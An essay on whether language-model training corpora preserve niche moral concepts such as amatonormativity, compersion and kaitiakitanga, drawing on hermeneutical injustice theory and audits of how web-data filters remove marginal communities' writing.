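# Large text corpora as stores of moral concepts that no single person knows

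## Moral concepts that small groups have and most people lack

A large language model is a computer program that learns to produce text from more writing than anyone could read in a lifetime. That writing includes newspapers and encyclopedias, but also activist leaflets, commune newsletters and the forums of people who live in unusual ways. Can such a model offer people moral concepts they have never come across?

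A moral concept picks out a pattern in how people act or live and marks it as good, bad, owed or wrong. "Exploitation", for example, picks out cases in which someone profits from another person's weak position, and anyone who uses the word has begun to object to them. Someone without the concept may still notice an unpaid hour and a bad contract, but will see them as separate annoyances and have no general complaint to make.

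People can have an experience for years before anyone has a concept for it, have the concept before they settle on a word, and repeat the word without understanding the concept. Philosophers use the term "hermeneutical resources" for whatever people draw on to make sense of their experience. Most of the discussion concerns words, concepts and ways of communicating, according to *What Are Hermeneutical Resources*, which raises the question of whether people also interpret themselves without using language. If they do, some of what a community understands may never be written down.

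### Carmita Wood and the missing name

The philosopher Miranda Fricker argued in *Epistemic Injustice* (2007) that lacking a concept can be an injustice. She uses the term "hermeneutical injustice" for cases where someone can't make sense of an important part of her social experience, or can't make it understood to the people she needs to tell, because people like her have had too little say in forming shared concepts.

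Fricker's central case is Carmita Wood, whose story *Transparency Politics and Its Limits* (Clanchy, 2023) retells. Wood took a job in a nuclear physics laboratory at Cornell University in 1966. A promotion five years later brought her into regular contact with a professor who brushed against her breasts and made sexual gestures in front of her. By 1974 the stress had given her chronic pain in one arm. She asked for a transfer, did not get it, and quit. When she applied for unemployment benefits, an official asked why she had left, and she managed to say only that her reasons were "personal". The New York Department of Labor rejected her claim and then her appeal. In 1975 she went to a former colleague, Lin Farley, whose feminist consciousness-raising group met to compare women's experiences. Every member recognized the story. They decided to hold a public speak-out and needed a name for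 its subject, and someone suggested "sexual harassment".

Fricker says that nobody had the concept before that meeting, and that Wood herself could not make proper sense of what was happening to her. This part of the account has not held up well. Berenstain (2020), in *White Feminist Gaslighting*, cites transcripts of Wood's hearing, in which Wood called the professor a "dirty old man" who treated women as "inferior beings". Wood had also complained to his superior before she left. Berenstain adds that Black women had been describing sexual coercion by employers for generations. One of them, Mabel Lincoln, told the anthropologist John Gwaltney that if you were a woman doing other people's washing and cooking, you would be "asked out of your clothes", because people take whatever they think they can get. Clanchy argues that a woman with no idea what had been going on would hardly have taken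 it to a feminist group.

The remaining point is narrower but still serious. Wood had something to report, but the official had no category for it, so she lost the money she needed for her two children.

### When the group has the concept and outsiders lack it

So one group may have a working concept that other people lack. Several critics, among them José Medina, Rebecca Mason and Kristie Dotson, objected that Fricker had overlooked this. Fricker (2016), in *Epistemic Injustice and the Preservation of Ignorance*, replied that her account had always allowed for it. She defines the shared pool of concepts there as containing only meanings that almost anyone can use and expect almost anyone else to understand. Many other meanings are used only within particular groups. Her example is "trans", which for a long time stayed within the trans community and then began to enter the shared pool.

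Goetze (2018), in *Hermeneutical Dissent and the Species of Hermeneutical Injustice*, restates the disagreement in terms of sets. Suppose each group in a society has its own set of concepts, C₁, C₂, …, Cₙ. Medina took Fricker's shared pool to be the union of these sets, so that a concept is missing from the pool only if no group has it. Fricker's pool is in fact the intersection, C₁ ∩ C₂ ∩ … ∩ Cₙ, which contains only the concepts that all the groups have. A niche moral concept belongs to one or a few of the sets, so it falls outside the intersection. Goetze's example is "agender", meaning without a gender, which many people in LGBTQ+ communities understand and many people elsewhere do not.

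A large body of text draws on whatever any group has written down, so its range of moral concepts is closer to everything groups have recorded than to what they all share. Goetze sorts hermeneutical injustice into six kinds according to who has the relevant concept. For each kind, one can ask who could learn something from a written source.

| Goetze's term | Who has the concept | Who could learn it from a text |
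|---|---|---|
| Effacement | Nobody | Nobody |
| Isolation | The sufferer alone | Her listeners, if she has written it down |
| Separation | A group other than her own | The sufferer |
| Ghettoization | The sufferer and her group | People outside the group |
| Exportation | The sufferer and another group | Her own group |
| Obstruction | The sufferer, her group and some others | The groups that still lack it |

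Goetze puts Wood in the first row. If Berenstain is right, she belongs further down, and a well-read official could have understood her.

Separation is the most promising case for a language model. Goetze illustrates it with Wendy Sanford, an upper-class Republican who became depressed after the birth of her son in the 1960s. She and her husband both blamed her for it. A friend persuaded her to attend a feminist meeting, where she learned about postpartum depression as a medical condition and stopped thinking of it as a personal failing. The concept already existed, but she hadn't heard of it because of the circles she moved in. A model that knew the concept might have led her to it, as the friend did. Goetze cautions, though, that if Sanford had drifted further from the feminists, she might have heard of postpartum depression and found the idea unintelligible.

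People can fail to apply even a concept that everybody has. Falbo (2022), in *Hermeneutical Injustice*, discusses Brock Turner, a Stanford swimmer convicted of sexually assaulting Chanel Miller while she was unconscious. Miller knew what had happened to her, and everyone involved in the case had the concept "rapist". But many people also had the concept "golden boy", the gifted and well-liked young man who could do no real wrong, and pictured rapists as monsters and strangers. Turner's father wrote to the judge about swimming and schoolwork. A childhood friend wrote that Turner was no monster. The judge sentenced Turner to six months in jail, and he served three.

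Falbo argues that the distorting concept either overrode the fitting one or was applied first and kept people from considering the fitting one. She calls this positive hermeneutical injustice because it comes from the presence of bad concepts, and uses "negative" for cases like Wood's, where a good concept is missing. Her argument rests on the difference between having a concept and applying it. Someone can know what a fruit is and still not think of an avocado as one, because they expect fruit to be sweet. This is a difficulty for language models, because text broad enough to contain a small group's concept also contains the common concepts that compete with it, probably far more often.

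### Amatonormativity, compersion and kaitiakitanga

The philosopher Elizabeth Brake coined the word "amatonormativity" and defined it in her book *Minimizing Marriage* (2012). She modelled it on "heteronormativity", the treatment of heterosexuality as the norm. It refers to the assumptions that all humans share the goal of a central, exclusive, amorous relationship, and that people should seek such a relationship in preference to other kinds. Brake hears it in remarks like "She hasn't found the one … yet". People go against it when they put a friendship above a romance, bring a friend to a formal event, or live with friends without looking for a romantic partner.

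Brake uses the concept to criticize the assumption as well as describe it. She argues that the assumption devalues friendship, discriminates against asexual and polyamorous people, and pushes others to enter or stay in relationships that are bad for them. The concept also illustrates Falbo's problem on a small scale. If a man of fifty shares a house with his oldest friend and wants no partner, people can easily describe him as lonely or immature. Everyone has those concepts, and they make it hard to consider that nothing is missing from his life.

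Brake, an academic, coined the word "amatonormativity" partly in response to what asexuals, polyamorists and contentedly single people were already writing, and communities then took it up. *An Introduction to Amatonormativity*, a leaflet on a website for aromantic people (those who feel little or no romantic attraction), credits Brake and stays close to her wording. Its one-sentence definition keeps the first half of hers, the supposedly universal goal of a romantic relationship, but leaves out the second. The pressure to put romance first appears a few lines later, among the harms. Someone who copied only the definition would have a weaker idea than Brake's.

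"Compersion" comes from Kerista, a commune in the Haight-Ashbury district of San Francisco from 1971 to 1991, whose members practised "polyfidelity", or faithfulness to several partners at once. *Glossary #2 of Keristan English* (Even Eve, 1985) defines compersion as the good feeling a person has when their own partners take pleasure in each other, and calls it "the antithesis of jealousy". By the commune's own account, members had the feeling first and wanted a word for it, which they got from an "alphabet board", apparently something like a Ouija board. *Not in the OED* (Preston-Kendal, 2022), a post to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, quotes the rest of the entry, which claims that nobody in the group then knew the similar anthropological term "comperage".

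"Compersion" names an emotion, but it also implies a judgement that jealousy is not the only fitting response to a partner's other love, and that a better one is worth cultivating. Its meaning varies even within Kerista's own material. The glossary definition is about one's partners being together, which suits a closed group in which everyone is involved with everyone. The front page of Kerista's website describes positive feelings about "your partner's other intimacies", which can include intimacy with someone who is not your partner.

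"Kaitiakitanga" is an old Māori concept. *Tiaki* means to guard or look after, a *kaitiaki* is one who does so, and the ending *-tanga* makes it a practice. The usual English translation, "guardianship" or "stewardship", leaves out who owes the care and why. Kaitiakitanga falls to the people with ancestral ties to a particular place, and it rests on *whakapapa*, the lines of descent that connect them to its land and waters as well as to one another. New Zealand's Resource Management Act of 1991 brought the word into planning law, so many non-Māori New Zealanders know it, but it remains obscure in most of the English-speaking world.

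### How a language model learns from text

A model learns from a body of text called its corpus. Software first splits the corpus into tokens, the units that the model reads and writes. A common word such as "friend" is usually a single token, but the software typically splits a rare word such as "amatonormativity" into several tokens that also appear in other words.

In pretraining, the first and longest stage of learning, the model gets a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training procedure then computes a penalty, usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that did come next. The penalty is about 0.7 for a probability of 0.5 and about 6.9 for a probability of 0.001. After each batch of text, the procedure slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its predictions, in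 whatever direction would have lowered the penalty. The model keeps no separate copy of the text, so whatever it retains of Brake's book or Kerista's glossary lies in those adjustments, mixed with the effects of everything else it has read.

A pretrained model does little more than continue text. Post-training turns it into an assistant, using example answers and feedback that rewards some ways of answering over others. The user supplies a prompt, which is the text the model responds to, and the model's parameters stay fixed while it responds.

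The model gets far more chances to learn about some words than others, because some occur much more often. According to Zipf's law, if the most common word in a corpus occurs C times, the r-th most common word occurs about C/r times.

In a small corpus that follows Zipf's law exactly and whose most common word occurs a million times, the tenth most common word occurs 100,000 times, the thousandth 1,000 times and the hundred-thousandth ten times. If these counts are rounded down, the corpus has a million different words, half of which occur exactly once, and a total length of about fourteen million words. The thousand most common words make up more than half of that total, while the half-million that occur once make up less than 4 percent. These rare words form the long tail, which includes the names of niche moral concepts.

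A rare word can still occur many times in a large corpus. A word that accounts for one token in a billion would most likely be absent from that small corpus, but it would occur ten thousand times in ten trillion tokens, a modest amount of training data for a recent model. The number of times a word occurs also doesn't measure how often the concept appears. A forum post that asks why everybody assumes the writer wants a boyfriend uses Brake's idea without her term, and a list of hashtags can contain the term without conveying anything about the idea.

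## The argument that a large corpus holds more moral concepts than any person

Some people hope that language models could do for their users what Wendy Sanford's friend did for her, and lead them to a concept they had never heard of. The optimistic argument, as one might call it, has five steps:

1. Different groups have different moral concepts, so all the groups together have more of them than any one person has.
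2. Small groups write down what their concepts mean and how they use them.
3. This writing ends up in the corpora on which developers train language models.
4. A model trained on such a corpus retains the concepts.
5. The model can bring out a concept for someone who needs it, even if that person has never heard of it.

If all five hold, a model can give someone a moral concept that nobody around them could have supplied.

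The claim about groups is nearly a truism, since it holds if any group has even one concept that the person lacks. It doesn't establish much, because the groups include bigots as well as Brake and Kerista, and a concept that is new to someone can still be a bad one.

The other four claims are empirical, and any of them could be false even if the others are true. A group may teach its concepts by word of mouth or discuss them only in private chats. Developers may filter its writing out of the corpus. The concept may appear too rarely for the model to retain it, or the model may retain it but still answer a question with a more common idea. If 80 percent of the remaining niche concepts got past each obstacle, only 41 percent would get past all four. At 50 percent, only 6 percent would. The argument could therefore hold for many concepts even if it fails for most of them.

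### How much more text a model gets than a reader

Someone who reads for an hour a day at 250 words a minute reads about 380 million words in 70 years. Alibaba reported in 2025 that it had trained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens in 119 languages and dialects. Meta reported about 40 trillion for Llama 4 Scout, but that figure includes images and video. These are among the largest corpus sizes that any developer has disclosed. If a token is roughly three-quarters of an English word, 36 trillion tokens are about 27 trillion words, or about 70,000 lifetimes of reading.

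The gap matters most for rare words. If a word accounts for one token in a billion and its occurrences are scattered at random, our reader, whose lifetime total is about 510 million tokens, has a 40 percent chance of ever seeing it (1 − e^−0.51). A corpus of 36 trillion tokens would contain it about 36,000 times. For a word a hundred times rarer, her chance drops to about half a percent, but the corpus would still contain it about 360 times.

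Real occurrences of a word are clustered. A polyamorous person may read "compersion" every week while the family next door never comes across it. People outside the group are therefore less likely to encounter the word than the calculation suggests, which strengthens the optimist's argument.

But the comparison exaggerates the model's advantage in other ways. A larger corpus is not necessarily more diverse, and Alibaba's total includes trillions of tokens that its earlier models generated. People also learn moral concepts from far less text than models do, and often from none. A child can learn "unfair" from a few quarrels over toys. Even so, a corpus may contain thousands of uses of a niche word that most people never encounter.

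### Knowledge that nobody has as a whole

The idea that a society can know more than any of its members is much older than language models. The economist Friedrich Hayek used it in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) to argue against central planning, because planners would need knowledge that is scattered among millions of people, much of it about passing local circumstances. A shipper, for instance, makes a living from knowing which steamers would otherwise sail half-empty. Hayek thought that prices let people use such knowledge without collecting it. If a source of tin fails, the price rises, and manufacturers everywhere use less tin without needing to know why.

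Hayek supports the truism about groups, but his view of local knowledge counts against the claim that they write their concepts down. He held that much of this knowledge can't go into the statistics a planner would work from. Someone who has looked after one stretch of shore for decades may know when its shellfish need to be left alone, and this may be a large part of what kaitiakitanga means there, even if no one has written it down. Prices are also a poor model for what the optimist wants, because the manufacturer learns from the price to save tin without learning anything about the mine, while a person who lacks a moral concept needs the concept itself.

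The philosopher Hilary Putnam made a similar point about words in *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975). He wrote that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech. His word "elm" still referred to elms, because other English speakers could tell the trees apart and he used the word as they did. Similarly, many people buy and wear gold, but few can test whether a ring is made of it. Putnam called this the division of linguistic labour.

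Moral words seem to work like this at least sometimes. A planning officer in New Zealand can use "kaitiakitanga" in a report and rely on the people with ancestral ties to the place to say what it requires. A language model might be in the same position, able to use the word and point users to people who know more, though deferring to others in this way may or may not be enough for understanding. The comparison with gold also has limits, because a chemist can settle whether a ring is gold, but no one has such authority over "compersion", whose meaning was already shifting within Kerista.

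The closest precedent for the optimistic argument comes from library science. In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, used the term "undiscovered public knowledge" for conclusions that follow from published findings but that nobody has drawn because nobody has put the findings together.

Swanson's main example was Raynaud's syndrome, in which the fingers and toes turn white and numb because cold or stress makes their small blood vessels contract. He read in medical papers on Raynaud's that patients tended to have unusually thick blood, platelets that clumped easily and vessels that narrowed too readily. In papers on fish oil, he read that eating it made blood thinner and platelets less likely to clump, and that it had favourable effects on the vessels. This implied that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's, but Swanson found no article that said so,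 and the two groups of researchers were not reading each other's work.

Three years later Ralph DiGiacomo and colleagues tested the idea. They randomly assigned 32 patients to take fish oil or olive oil for twelve weeks and measured how well the patients tolerated cold. Fish oil helped only those whose Raynaud's was not caused by another disease.

Something similar could happen with a moral concept. Suppose the man of fifty who shares a house with his oldest friend tells a chatbot that he is content, but that his family treats him as if he were still waiting for his life to start. Brake's book describes the same treatment and calls it "amatonormativity". The description connects his complaint to her concept, as thick blood connected Raynaud's to fish oil, even if he doesn't know the word.

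This is harder than Swanson's case in two ways. Medical researchers use fairly standard terms for blood and platelets, whereas people describe the same slight in many ways. Doctors could also run a trial to test the connection. If the chatbot tells the man about amatonormativity when he is actually lonely, only he can find that out, and the new concept may make it harder for him to tell.

The optimist also has less to show than Swanson did. Nobody had drawn the conclusion about fish oil before Swanson did, but plenty of people already know what amatonormativity is, even though no one knows every such concept. A model could be very useful just by teaching people concepts that others already have.

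### Models as cultural technologies

The most developed current version of the argument treats language models as a successor to the library and the printing press. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) argues that we should see models as a way for people to use information that other people have gathered, rather than as intelligent agents. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application, for example, is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants. By the same reasoning, a user who asks about jealousy is dealing indirectly with the members of Kerista, if their glossary is in the corpus. The optimistic argument can use this reasoning without denying that models are agents, because a model may be a store of other people's concepts whatever else it is.

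Farrell and colleagues also draw on Hayek. They compare models to prices, election results and government statistics, which all reduce a lot of detail to something people can use. Such summaries are "lossy", meaning that they leave out details that can't be recovered from the summary. But a model's summary is in words, so unlike a price, it can convey what a concept means.

The article also makes a more ambitious suggestion, that models might find patterns in human culture "invisible to any particular human". This is closer to Swanson's undiscovered knowledge than to passing on what some group already knows. Unlike an ordinary chatbot, the systems the article proposes for this would either have several models with different perspectives argue with one another or look for gaps between fields of expertise.

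Models reproduce the patterns of text well on average, so they tend to be most accurate about what is common in the corpus and least accurate about what is rare, including niche concepts. Suppose training cut the penalty on some word from 6.9 to 0.7, a large improvement. If the word accounts for one token in a billion, the average penalty over the whole corpus would fall by only about six billionths. Slightly better guesses about common words would lower it far more. Farrell and colleagues worry that this could make culture more uniform, as Max Weber feared that markets and bureaucracies would. John Stuart Mill hoped instead that trade would acquaint people with other ways of life. The optimistic argument applies Mill's hope to chatbots, but the tendency toward uniformity that worried Weber works against it.

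Cosma Shalizi (2025), one of the four authors, takes the library comparison further in a blog post, *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions*. He likens models to the paper card catalogues with which students once found books. Both put people in touch with the work of other minds, and he thinks fearing that a model will run wild makes about as much sense as fearing that a catalogue will. For moral concepts, a model has one clear advantage, because a catalogue is most useful to people who know the name of their subject. Carmita Wood could not have looked up "sexual harassment" in 1974, but she could have described the professor's behaviour to a chatbot. But a model usually answers in its own words and may not cite the source of an idea, whereas a card leads to a book with an author.

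Shalizi borrows the historian Jacques Barzun's distinction between "intelligence", the ability of a living individual, and "intellect", what a community has stored in its alphabets, conventions and habits of argument. On this view, models offer stored intellect. They have learned nearly all the formulas and stereotypes of written culture, including many that people use without ever having consciously spelled them out. This supports the optimist's case about groups that don't define their terms. A forum's members may never explain what they mean by a good partner, but hundreds of posts praising some people and complaining about others could still convey it.

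Users of a language model get access to what Shalizi calls the "external forms of a myriad traditions". The word "external" matters because someone can learn how a community talks without sharing its concerns. In a footnote, he writes that markets and scientific disciplines achieve things no individual mind could, but he doubts whether cultural traditions do, and he has no idea what such achievements would be for a language model.

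His account of how models handle new questions suggests a further risk. A model has rarely seen a user's exact words before, so it has to treat them as similar to other words it has seen. Statisticians call this smoothing. It lets the model give a sensible answer where a strict record of past text would give none, but it also determines which differences the model ignores. If the model treats "kaitiakitanga" as interchangeable with "stewardship", it will answer fluently but leave out the concept's connection to ancestors. This risk is probably greatest for rare concepts that resemble common ones, as many niche moral concepts do.

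Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, relies on a milder form of the argument. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, January 2026), which Anthropic uses in training, sets out the values the company wants Claude to have. Askell and colleagues expect Claude to reason with human concepts by default because it learned from human text, and the version on Anthropic's website keeps that sentence. They add in the January text that ethical reasoning need not begin by defining words such as "goodness" and "virtue". It can draw instead on the "full richness and subtlety of human practice", including people's arguments over what those words mean. They also hope that Claude will one day see some ethical matters more clearly than they do and help them see better.

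These passages treat the human record as something to reason with, but they concern human ethics in general, and a model could satisfy them using only concepts that everyone has. Some of the document's other aims may even favour such common concepts. Askell and colleagues want people from many ethical traditions to recognize Claude as sensible, and on political and social topics they ask it to prefer neutral terms to politically loaded ones where possible. "Amatonormativity" is a loaded term, so a model that followed this advice strictly might describe the man's situation in neutral language without giving him the concept. But Askell and colleagues also warn against pushing users towards a single set of views, and a model can more easily avoid that if it can offer several ways of seeing a situation.

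### Evidence that models have moral concepts to offer

*Value Kaleidoscope* (2023), by Taylor Sorensen and colleagues, was an early attempt to measure the range of a model's moral concepts. They had OpenAI's GPT-4 list the values, rights and duties relevant to each of about 31,000 situations written by people. For example, friendship counts in favor of lying to spare a friend's feelings, while honesty counts against it. GPT-4 produced 218,000 entries, and human annotators approved 91 percent of those they checked. The researchers then trained a smaller model on the entries, and people preferred its lists to GPT-4's, finding them more accurate and broader.

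The study let annotators add any values they thought GPT-4 had overlooked, and they did so in well under 1 percent of cases. This is probably strong evidence of breadth, at least for widely shared values.

Asking annotators whether a list is missing anything tells us very little about niche concepts, because people can't notice the absence of a concept they don't have. If one person in a thousand knows a concept, the chance that a group of three annotators includes someone who knows it is 0.3 percent. That person must also see a situation where the concept applies and think of it. A list with no niche concepts could therefore pass this check easily. GPT-4 had also been through post-training, so we can't tell from this study whether its values came from the corpus or from the people who later shaped its answers.

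Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, asked whether moral judgments could already be drawn out of pretrained models that had no post-training. They used four fairly small models with public parameters: two versions of Llama 3.1, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and one model each from the Mistral and OLMo 2 families.

The method, Internal Coherence Maximization, needs no correct answers from humans. It starts with a set of claims, such as that it is polite to quit a job without notice, and gives a few of them random labels, true or false. It then proposes labels for further claims and revises earlier ones, looking for a set of labels that scores well on

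Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled claims) − a penalty for contradictions,

where xᵢ is a claim, yᵢ is its label and P is the probability that the model gives to that label. The sum is high when each label is easy for the model to predict from the rest. If the labels follow one idea consistently, such as whether an act is wrong, they predict one another well, while random labels don't. The procedure keeps a change that raises the score and occasionally keeps one that lowers it, so that it doesn't get stuck too early.

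Alizadeh and colleagues compared the resulting labels with human judgments. On 2,024 items from the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of everyday moral judgments by crowdworkers, all four models reached at least 81 percent agreement. When the researchers simply asked the smaller Llama model for its answers, it did barely better than chance. The post-trained chat versions also did worse than the new method. On ETHICS, a second collection of moral questions, results varied with the kind of question:

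| Model and kind of question | Agreement when simply asked | Agreement with the new method |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, everyday morality | 65% | 86% |
| Mistral 7B, everyday morality | 67% | 96% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, duties and justice | about 58% | about 80% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, which outcome is better | 52% | 60% |
| Mistral 7B, which outcome is better | 49% | 60% |

This is good evidence that models gain a great deal of ordinary moral judgment from pretraining, and that their answers to a plain question can show far less of it than they have. The 96 percent figure needs some caution because the models may have seen part of the material in training. ETHICS has been public for years, and some of its longer cases come from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly.

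The researchers also tested whether the models would affirm human rights for everyone. They combined 38 statements based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 descriptions of people to make 8,094 statements. The pretrained models erred on 12 percent of them, the chat versions on 10 percent and the new method on 4 percent. The descriptions included agender, asexual and polyamorous people, but the method helped least in the categories of sexual orientation, gender identity and religion. In any case, affirming that polyamorous people have a right to property doesn't require a model to have learned what compersion is.

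The main tests also leave out niche concepts because of how their questions are chosen. ETHICS used English speakers recruited in the United States, Canada and Britain and excluded items on which annotators disagreed, sometimes requiring four out of five to give the same answer. This filtering is sensible if the aim is to have clear right answers, but it also removes cases that a small group would judge differently from everyone else, so the remaining items stay close to Fricker's shared pool.

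The method would have trouble with niche concepts even with better questions. It looks for one idea that fits a whole set of claims, and Alizadeh and colleagues note that it seems to work only when that idea is already prominent in the model. For a set of claims about people who live with friends and want no partner, labels based on amatonormativity would be consistent with one another, but so would labels based on the common view that such people are lonely or immature. A model trained on far more text expressing the common view would predict those labels more easily. The researchers say it is still unclear whether the need for prominence comes from the method or from the models.

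## Which moral vocabularies reach the training data

The optimistic argument assumes that small groups write about their concepts and that this writing ends up in corpora. In the best-known objection, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) argued that a corpus can cover much of the web and still mostly reflect people whose views already dominate. Young people and people in rich countries are more likely to be online, for instance, and the paper cites surveys in which women made up 9 to 15 percent of Wikipedia's editors. Crawling and filtering then favour the same people.

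This argument is largely right about proportions, but a model could learn a niche concept from a tiny share of a corpus if that share amounted to enough text. Suppose people have written N tokens in all, a group has written a share s of them, and crawling and filtering let through a fraction k of the group's text. The corpus then contains N × s × k tokens by the group. A large N can make up for a small s or a small k, but not if either is zero. The important question at each step is therefore whether it removes only some of a community's writing or all of it.

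### Text that no crawler collects

*Socially Responsible Data for Large Multilingual Language Models* (Smart, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2024) points out that many languages are mainly spoken and have no official spelling or writing system. If elders teach a concept only in speech, s is zero and a bigger corpus won't help. The same can happen in English. Lin Farley's group worked out what its members had in common by talking, and outsiders could read about it only because the women decided to go public. Bender and colleagues also note that corpora miss social movements that leave few documents and get little press.

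Other groups write a great deal, but in group chats and members-only forums that crawlers can't enter. Some may choose these spaces because they keep out harassers. Bender and colleagues cite research on Twitter describing people who received death threats and then lost their own accounts, while the accounts that had sent the threats stayed up. Some of the groups with the most to say about mistreatment may therefore be among the hardest to find in a corpus.

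Most openly documented corpora get their public web pages from Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive. Its October 2026 archive has 2.16 billion pages. Common Crawl has described crawls that start from the homepages of the top 60 million sites and follow at most six links from each, with extra pages in 130 less-represented languages. Bender and colleagues worry about sites that few others link to, such as those of a community of older bloggers in the United States and Britain who discuss what counts as age discrimination. Writing like this could teach a model a niche moral concept.

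They don't measure how many such blogs are missing. Developers usually combine many crawls, so a page has several chances to be included. If a page had a 5 percent chance of getting into each of 96 independent crawls, it would have a 99 percent chance of getting into at least one. But the crawls aren't independent, and all of them may miss a blog because nobody links to it.

### How blocklists and quality classifiers work

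Developers discard most of what crawlers collect. According to *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023), removing non-English documents cut the collection by about half, and filtering and deduplication then each halved what remained, leaving roughly one document in eight.

The crudest filter is a blocklist of web addresses, which removes whole sites at once. RefinedWeb's list had 4.6 million domains. *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022) describes another, originally made to control internet access in schools, whose "adult" section includes some social networks because their users can post adult material. If a small community does all its writing on one listed site, none of that writing reaches the training data.

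A word-list filter can drop a whole page for one listed word, so long pages are more likely to be lost. Google researchers made the C4 corpus from a single web crawl of April 2019 and dropped every page that contained any of about 400 words, most of them related to sex and including "sex" itself. If one token in 10,000 is a listed word and such words occur at random, a page of 400 tokens has a 96 percent chance of surviving, but an essay of 10,000 tokens has only a 37 percent chance. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) reports counts for C4 that fit this pattern. The list removed 8 percent of the pages but 21 percent of the tokens, so the removed pages were on average more than three times as long as those that stayed. A thorough essay on compersion would probably have been removed, since few people could write at length about jealousy among several partners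 without using the word "sex".

Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the removed pages into 50 clusters by their vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, with 31 percent of the pages, were largely sexual. Others were about medicine, law or politics. The list was more likely to catch pages that mentioned sexual orientations than those that mentioned races or ethnicities. But in a small sample of removed pages, only 22 percent of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36 percent of those mentioning "gay" were free of sexual or offensive content, which means the developers intended much of this loss.

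The researchers also used software trained on tweets to estimate each page's dialect. The word list removed 42 percent of pages in African American English, 32 percent in Hispanic-aligned English and 6 percent in white-aligned English. Afterwards, African American English made up 0.07 percent of the corpus.

This strongly supports Bender and colleagues' claim about proportions, but the absolute amount of text is still large. 0.07 percent of C4's 365 million pages is about 255,000 pages. At C4's average page length, that is about 110 million tokens, or about fifteen years of reading at an hour a day. The word list removed less than half of the African American English, and corpora have since grown by far more than that. The English part of FineWeb, a newer public corpus, has more than 15 trillion tokens according to *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), nearly a hundred times as many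 as C4. If African American English had the same share there, it would account for about 10 billion tokens.

A dialect isn't a moral vocabulary, and software trained on tweets may misjudge web pages. Still, the figures show that a vocabulary can be plentiful in absolute terms even when it is badly underrepresented. The proportions also matter because rare concepts compete with common ones, and C4 has about 1,400 pages in white-aligned English for each page in African American English.

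Quality classifiers use a subtler test than word lists. A developer picks reference texts that count as good, such as Wikipedia articles, books, or pages that Reddit users have linked to and upvoted. The developer then trains a small program to tell these from random web pages. In a common version, the program computes

P(reference | page) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + Σⱼ wⱼxⱼ)),

where xⱼ measures how much the page uses feature j, typically a word or short phrase, and training sets the constant b and the weights wⱼ. The developer drops pages with low scores or samples them less often. The score therefore measures how much a page resembles the reference texts, which is a rather loose stand-in for quality.

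*AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) tested ten quality and language filters on pages from 10.3 million websites whose creators had described themselves on an "about" page. When the researchers kept only the top-scoring tenth of all pages, the classifier trained on Wikipedia kept 26 percent of pages from sites about research and universities, compared with the roughly 10 percent that a filter with no preference among topics would have kept. When they instead dropped the lowest-scoring tenth, the same classifier dropped about 20 percent of pages by people who called themselves "momma" or "mama". A philosopher's article on motherhood would therefore probably be more likely to pass this filter than a site where new mothers compare experiences, although Wendy Sanford got her concept from a meeting more like the site.

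Lucy and colleagues found that nearly all the filters favored individuals over organizations, even within the same topic. They had expected the opposite, since organizations can afford editors. Businesses tend to write short, repetitive pages about their products. Personal blogs benefit from this, though less so if they resemble nothing in the reference texts.

Quality classifiers usually remove much more than word lists do. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, ran seven filters on web pages from an August 2024 crawl and measured the share of mentions of well-known people that each one removed. C4's word list removed 2 to 4 percent, depending on the people's gender and origin. Three classifiers for toxic language each removed less than 1 percent. A quality classifier trained on Wikipedia removed 11 to 17 percent, and one trained on pages linked from Reddit removed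 33 to 45 percent. Both quality classifiers removed mentions of men more often than mentions of women, while the word list removed mentions of women more often.

Whether this hurts niche vocabularies depends on the cutoff. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) found that quality classifiers help mainly by discarding bad text, and that the text they keep need not look much like the reference texts, so a lenient filter may do little damage. Some developers are much stricter. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) tested classifiers that keep as little as 10 or 20 percent of the text. The highest-ranked samples were well structured and full of information, unlike many forum posts by people struggling to explain what is wrong.

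Outsiders can't check what filters do to the leading models. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports and found that developers had become less open about filtering. In the reports on DeepSeek-V3 and Mixtral, for example, they found no mention of filtering harmful text from pretraining data.

### The 2026 audit of filters

The most recent audit of filters for harmful text is from June 2026. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, took about 103,000 English documents from Common Crawl and extracted sentences that mention people's gender or region of origin. They ran four filters on them. HateBase is a list of slurs, mostly about race and women, and Shutterstock is the sexual word list that C4's developers used. The other two are classifiers, one from the Dolma corpus, which its developers trained on toxic comments, and HateBERT, which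 learned from Reddit communities banned for abuse. These are the rates for transgender people and for people who are cisgender, meaning not transgender:

| Filter | Cisgender mentions flagged | Transgender mentions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock word list | 48.5% | 76.8% |
| HateBase word list | 5.7% | 3.5% |
| Dolma classifier | 23.0% | 20.5% |
| HateBERT classifier | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Only the sexual word list showed a large gap against transgender people. It also flagged 61 percent of mentions of women and 47 percent of mentions of men. HateBase showed a slight gap in the opposite direction for transgender people because its slurs mostly target other groups.

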